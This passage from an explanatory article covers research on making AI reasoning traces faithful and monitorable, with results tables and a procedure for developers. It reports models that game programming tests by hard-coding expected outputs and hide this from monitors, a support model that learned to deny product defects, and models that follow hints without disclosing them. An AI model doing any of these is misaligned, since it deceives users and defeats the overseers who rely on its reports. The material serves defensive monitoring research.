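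If altering the trace causes a shift of 0.6 and altering the prompt causes a shift of 0.2, the balance is 0.5. A negative balance means that the answer depends more on the prompt than on the trace. The balance became increasingly negative with ordinary GRPO but stayed near or above zero with the first three changes. With those changes, then, the answers not only mentioned the guess but also came to depend on the written steps.

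In the second experiment, models repaired programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. A model can cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program. Under every training method, the models learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and they used such tables more and more. With ordinary GRPO, the traces almost never revealed this. None of the four changes stopped the cheating, but three made the traces reveal it much more often. The exception was blocking learning through the direct connections.

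In the third test, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics without hints, using either CoT Gradient or GRPO. When they later added wrong hints, the two versions followed them about equally often. But as training went on, the GRPO version became less likely to disclose that it was following a hint, while the CoT Gradient version continued to disclose it. Both were equally accurate without hints. This is the most encouraging of the three results for revision, because the training never included the kind of influence that the model later disclosed. However, the models are small, and none of the tests used hints drawn from other attempts.

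### Training for monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards traces for containing information about the output that follows them. The model writes a group of traces and outputs for the same question, and each trace earns:

reward = [log P(output | question, its own trace) − log(average P(output | question, trace) over the group)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose the output is a single token, 33. The trace that produced it gives it a probability of 0.8, and three other traces each give it 0.2. The average across all four is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If all four traces make 33 equally likely, the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the less informative traces, so the model can't raise its score just by improving the ones that are already clear. Training also limits how much the model can change which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages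 it from inventing a private code. No monitor is used in training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

The paper tests this on models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. A separate version received a reward for longer traces, to check whether length alone explained any gains:

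| | Before | Monitorability training | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Solutions that pass hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor detects | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Both trained versions wrote traces of about the same length, so length explains little of the improvement in detection. Most of the cheating disappeared because the model shifted to reasoning that led to correct programs, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of what remained. In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases involving a defect, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

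The training also partly repaired traces that had become too short to follow. It recovered 56.3% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost on science questions, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6%.

A model could earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace, without reasoning any better. To check for this, the researchers removed the copied answers they detected and tested monitorability again. The scores hardly changed, and the trained models kept their advantage on traces that had contained no copied answers.

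That check rules out the crudest trick but not rationalisation. If a model settles on 33 and then writes an argument for it, the argument may predict 33 very well even with the number deleted. The forward and backward revisions of the worked problem would probably earn similar rewards.

The better evidence comes from cutting traces short and measuring the effect on the output. After training, the outputs depended more on the traces in the programming and customer-support tests, but not on three benchmarks of harmful requests. Monitors still got better at predicting unsafe responses on those benchmarks, partly because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a request and then refused it. A trace can therefore become a better predictor of a model's output without having more influence on that output.

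### Selecting traces that work on other problems

A developer can also leave the model as it is and be more selective about which traces to keep. In their method ECI2D, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, test whether the reasoning in a trace also works on similar problems:

1. The model writes a trace for a problem with a known answer, and a program discards the trace if its answer is wrong.
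2. A model converts the remaining trace into a short computer program.
3. The method finds other problems with the same structure, usually three. A model adapts the program to each one by changing only the input values.
4. The adapted programs run, and the trace stays in the collection if enough of their answers are correct.

Ye and colleagues call this a causal intervention because they impose the reasoning from one problem on another and observe the result. In the worked problem, a trace might find the overlap by multiplying 4 by 6 and halving the result, which gives 12 and leads to the correct answer, 33. When counting the numbers up to 100 divisible by 6 or by 9, the same rule gives an overlap of multiples of 27 instead of 18, and an answer of 24 instead of 22. This test could therefore reject a trace that a filter based on correct answers would keep.

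The choice of similar problems matters. The halving rule also works for 6 and 10 and for 4 and 10, so a trace that uses it would pass if those were the test problems. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut will survive if it works on all the chosen problems, and they describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

A trace doesn't even need to pass the test to be faithful, if faithfulness means that the trace reflects what led the model to its answer. A model that really used the halving rule would write a faithful trace that fails. A rationalised trace would pass if its method were sound. The backward revision might also pass, because converting it into a program requires specifying where the 12 comes from, and a helpful model would probably fill in the correct rule. Ye and colleagues note that they did not measure such silent repairs. The test is better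 understood as a check on whether the reasoning generalises, which is still valuable for training material.

Ye and colleagues used the selected traces as examples in a prompt, not for training. With Qwen2.5-7B, these are the results on the hardest version of a set of school word problems:

| Selection of examples | Traces kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 93% | 58.1% |
| Correct answer, with a program added to each trace | 90% | 62.1% |
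| Works on three similar problems, with the program | 57% | 65.3% |

More than half of the 7.2-point gain came from adding programs to the examples, so selection itself added about 3 points. With Llama-3-8B, selection added less than one point. When Ye and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring each trace to work on a sample of five similar problems instead of three, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 56.3%, below the result for correct answers alone. The larger samples included less similar problems, so sound traces failed too, and the collection shrank from 4,239 to 2,417.

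### A working procedure

The following procedure is for developers who want to train on revised traces or show them to readers. No experiment has tested it as a whole, so each step is accompanied by the evidence or reason for it.

1. Have the model solve the problem several times without the answer, and use the known answer only to check the results. This step has the strongest support, because Lee and colleagues found answer-blind traces much better for training in mathematics than traces written to reach the answer. Peng and colleagues' comparison with the best of three attempts points the same way. If an attempt succeeds, it can go into the training set without any revision.

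2. If every attempt fails, start with a critique that only locates the error. Give the corrected step if that doesn't work, and the answer only as a last resort. The order is a judgment. HINT's abstract hints trained better models than complete or partial solutions did, but those results concern accuracy, and a model that has only a location may simply fail again.

3. Ask for a derivation or an outline in the revision prompt, and don't rely on an instruction to conceal the answer. The anchoring scores and the derive-first result support this for single traces. Don't reward the model for avoiding suspicious phrases either, because Google's training run suggests that it may learn to omit them while continuing the behaviour.

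4. Store the original attempts, the critiques and the exact prompt with each revision, and note whether the prompt contained a correct answer or a successful attempt. This is also a judgment, but the reason is practical. As the ThinkTwice example showed, a revision can leave out recalculations that only the original attempt records. Without the prompt, nobody could later repeat the revision with one detail changed.

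5. Test a sample before using the rest. Swap the answers in the earlier attempts to see whether the revisions follow them and whether the traces acknowledge it. For problems with a clear method, try the same reasoning on similar problems, including some that differ enough to expose a lucky rule. The first test detects hidden dependence and the second detects reasoning that doesn't generalise, so a batch can pass one and fail the other. Published experiments support the individual techniques, but their use on revisions is an extrapolation. If many revisions follow the swapped answers silently, the sensible response is to discard the batch or go back to the first step, since asking the model to reword the traces would hide the problem.

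6. Present a revision as a revision. This is a judgment. A rationalised trace misleads by posing as a derivation, and an accurate label removes at least part of that pretence, even when nobody can tell how the model arrived at each step. For the forward revision of the worked problem, the label could read: "Rewritten after two failed attempts. A critic pointed out that 12 is on both lists and is not a multiple of 24. The model had not seen the correct answer." For the backward revision, the last sentence would be: "The prompt gave the correct answer, 33."
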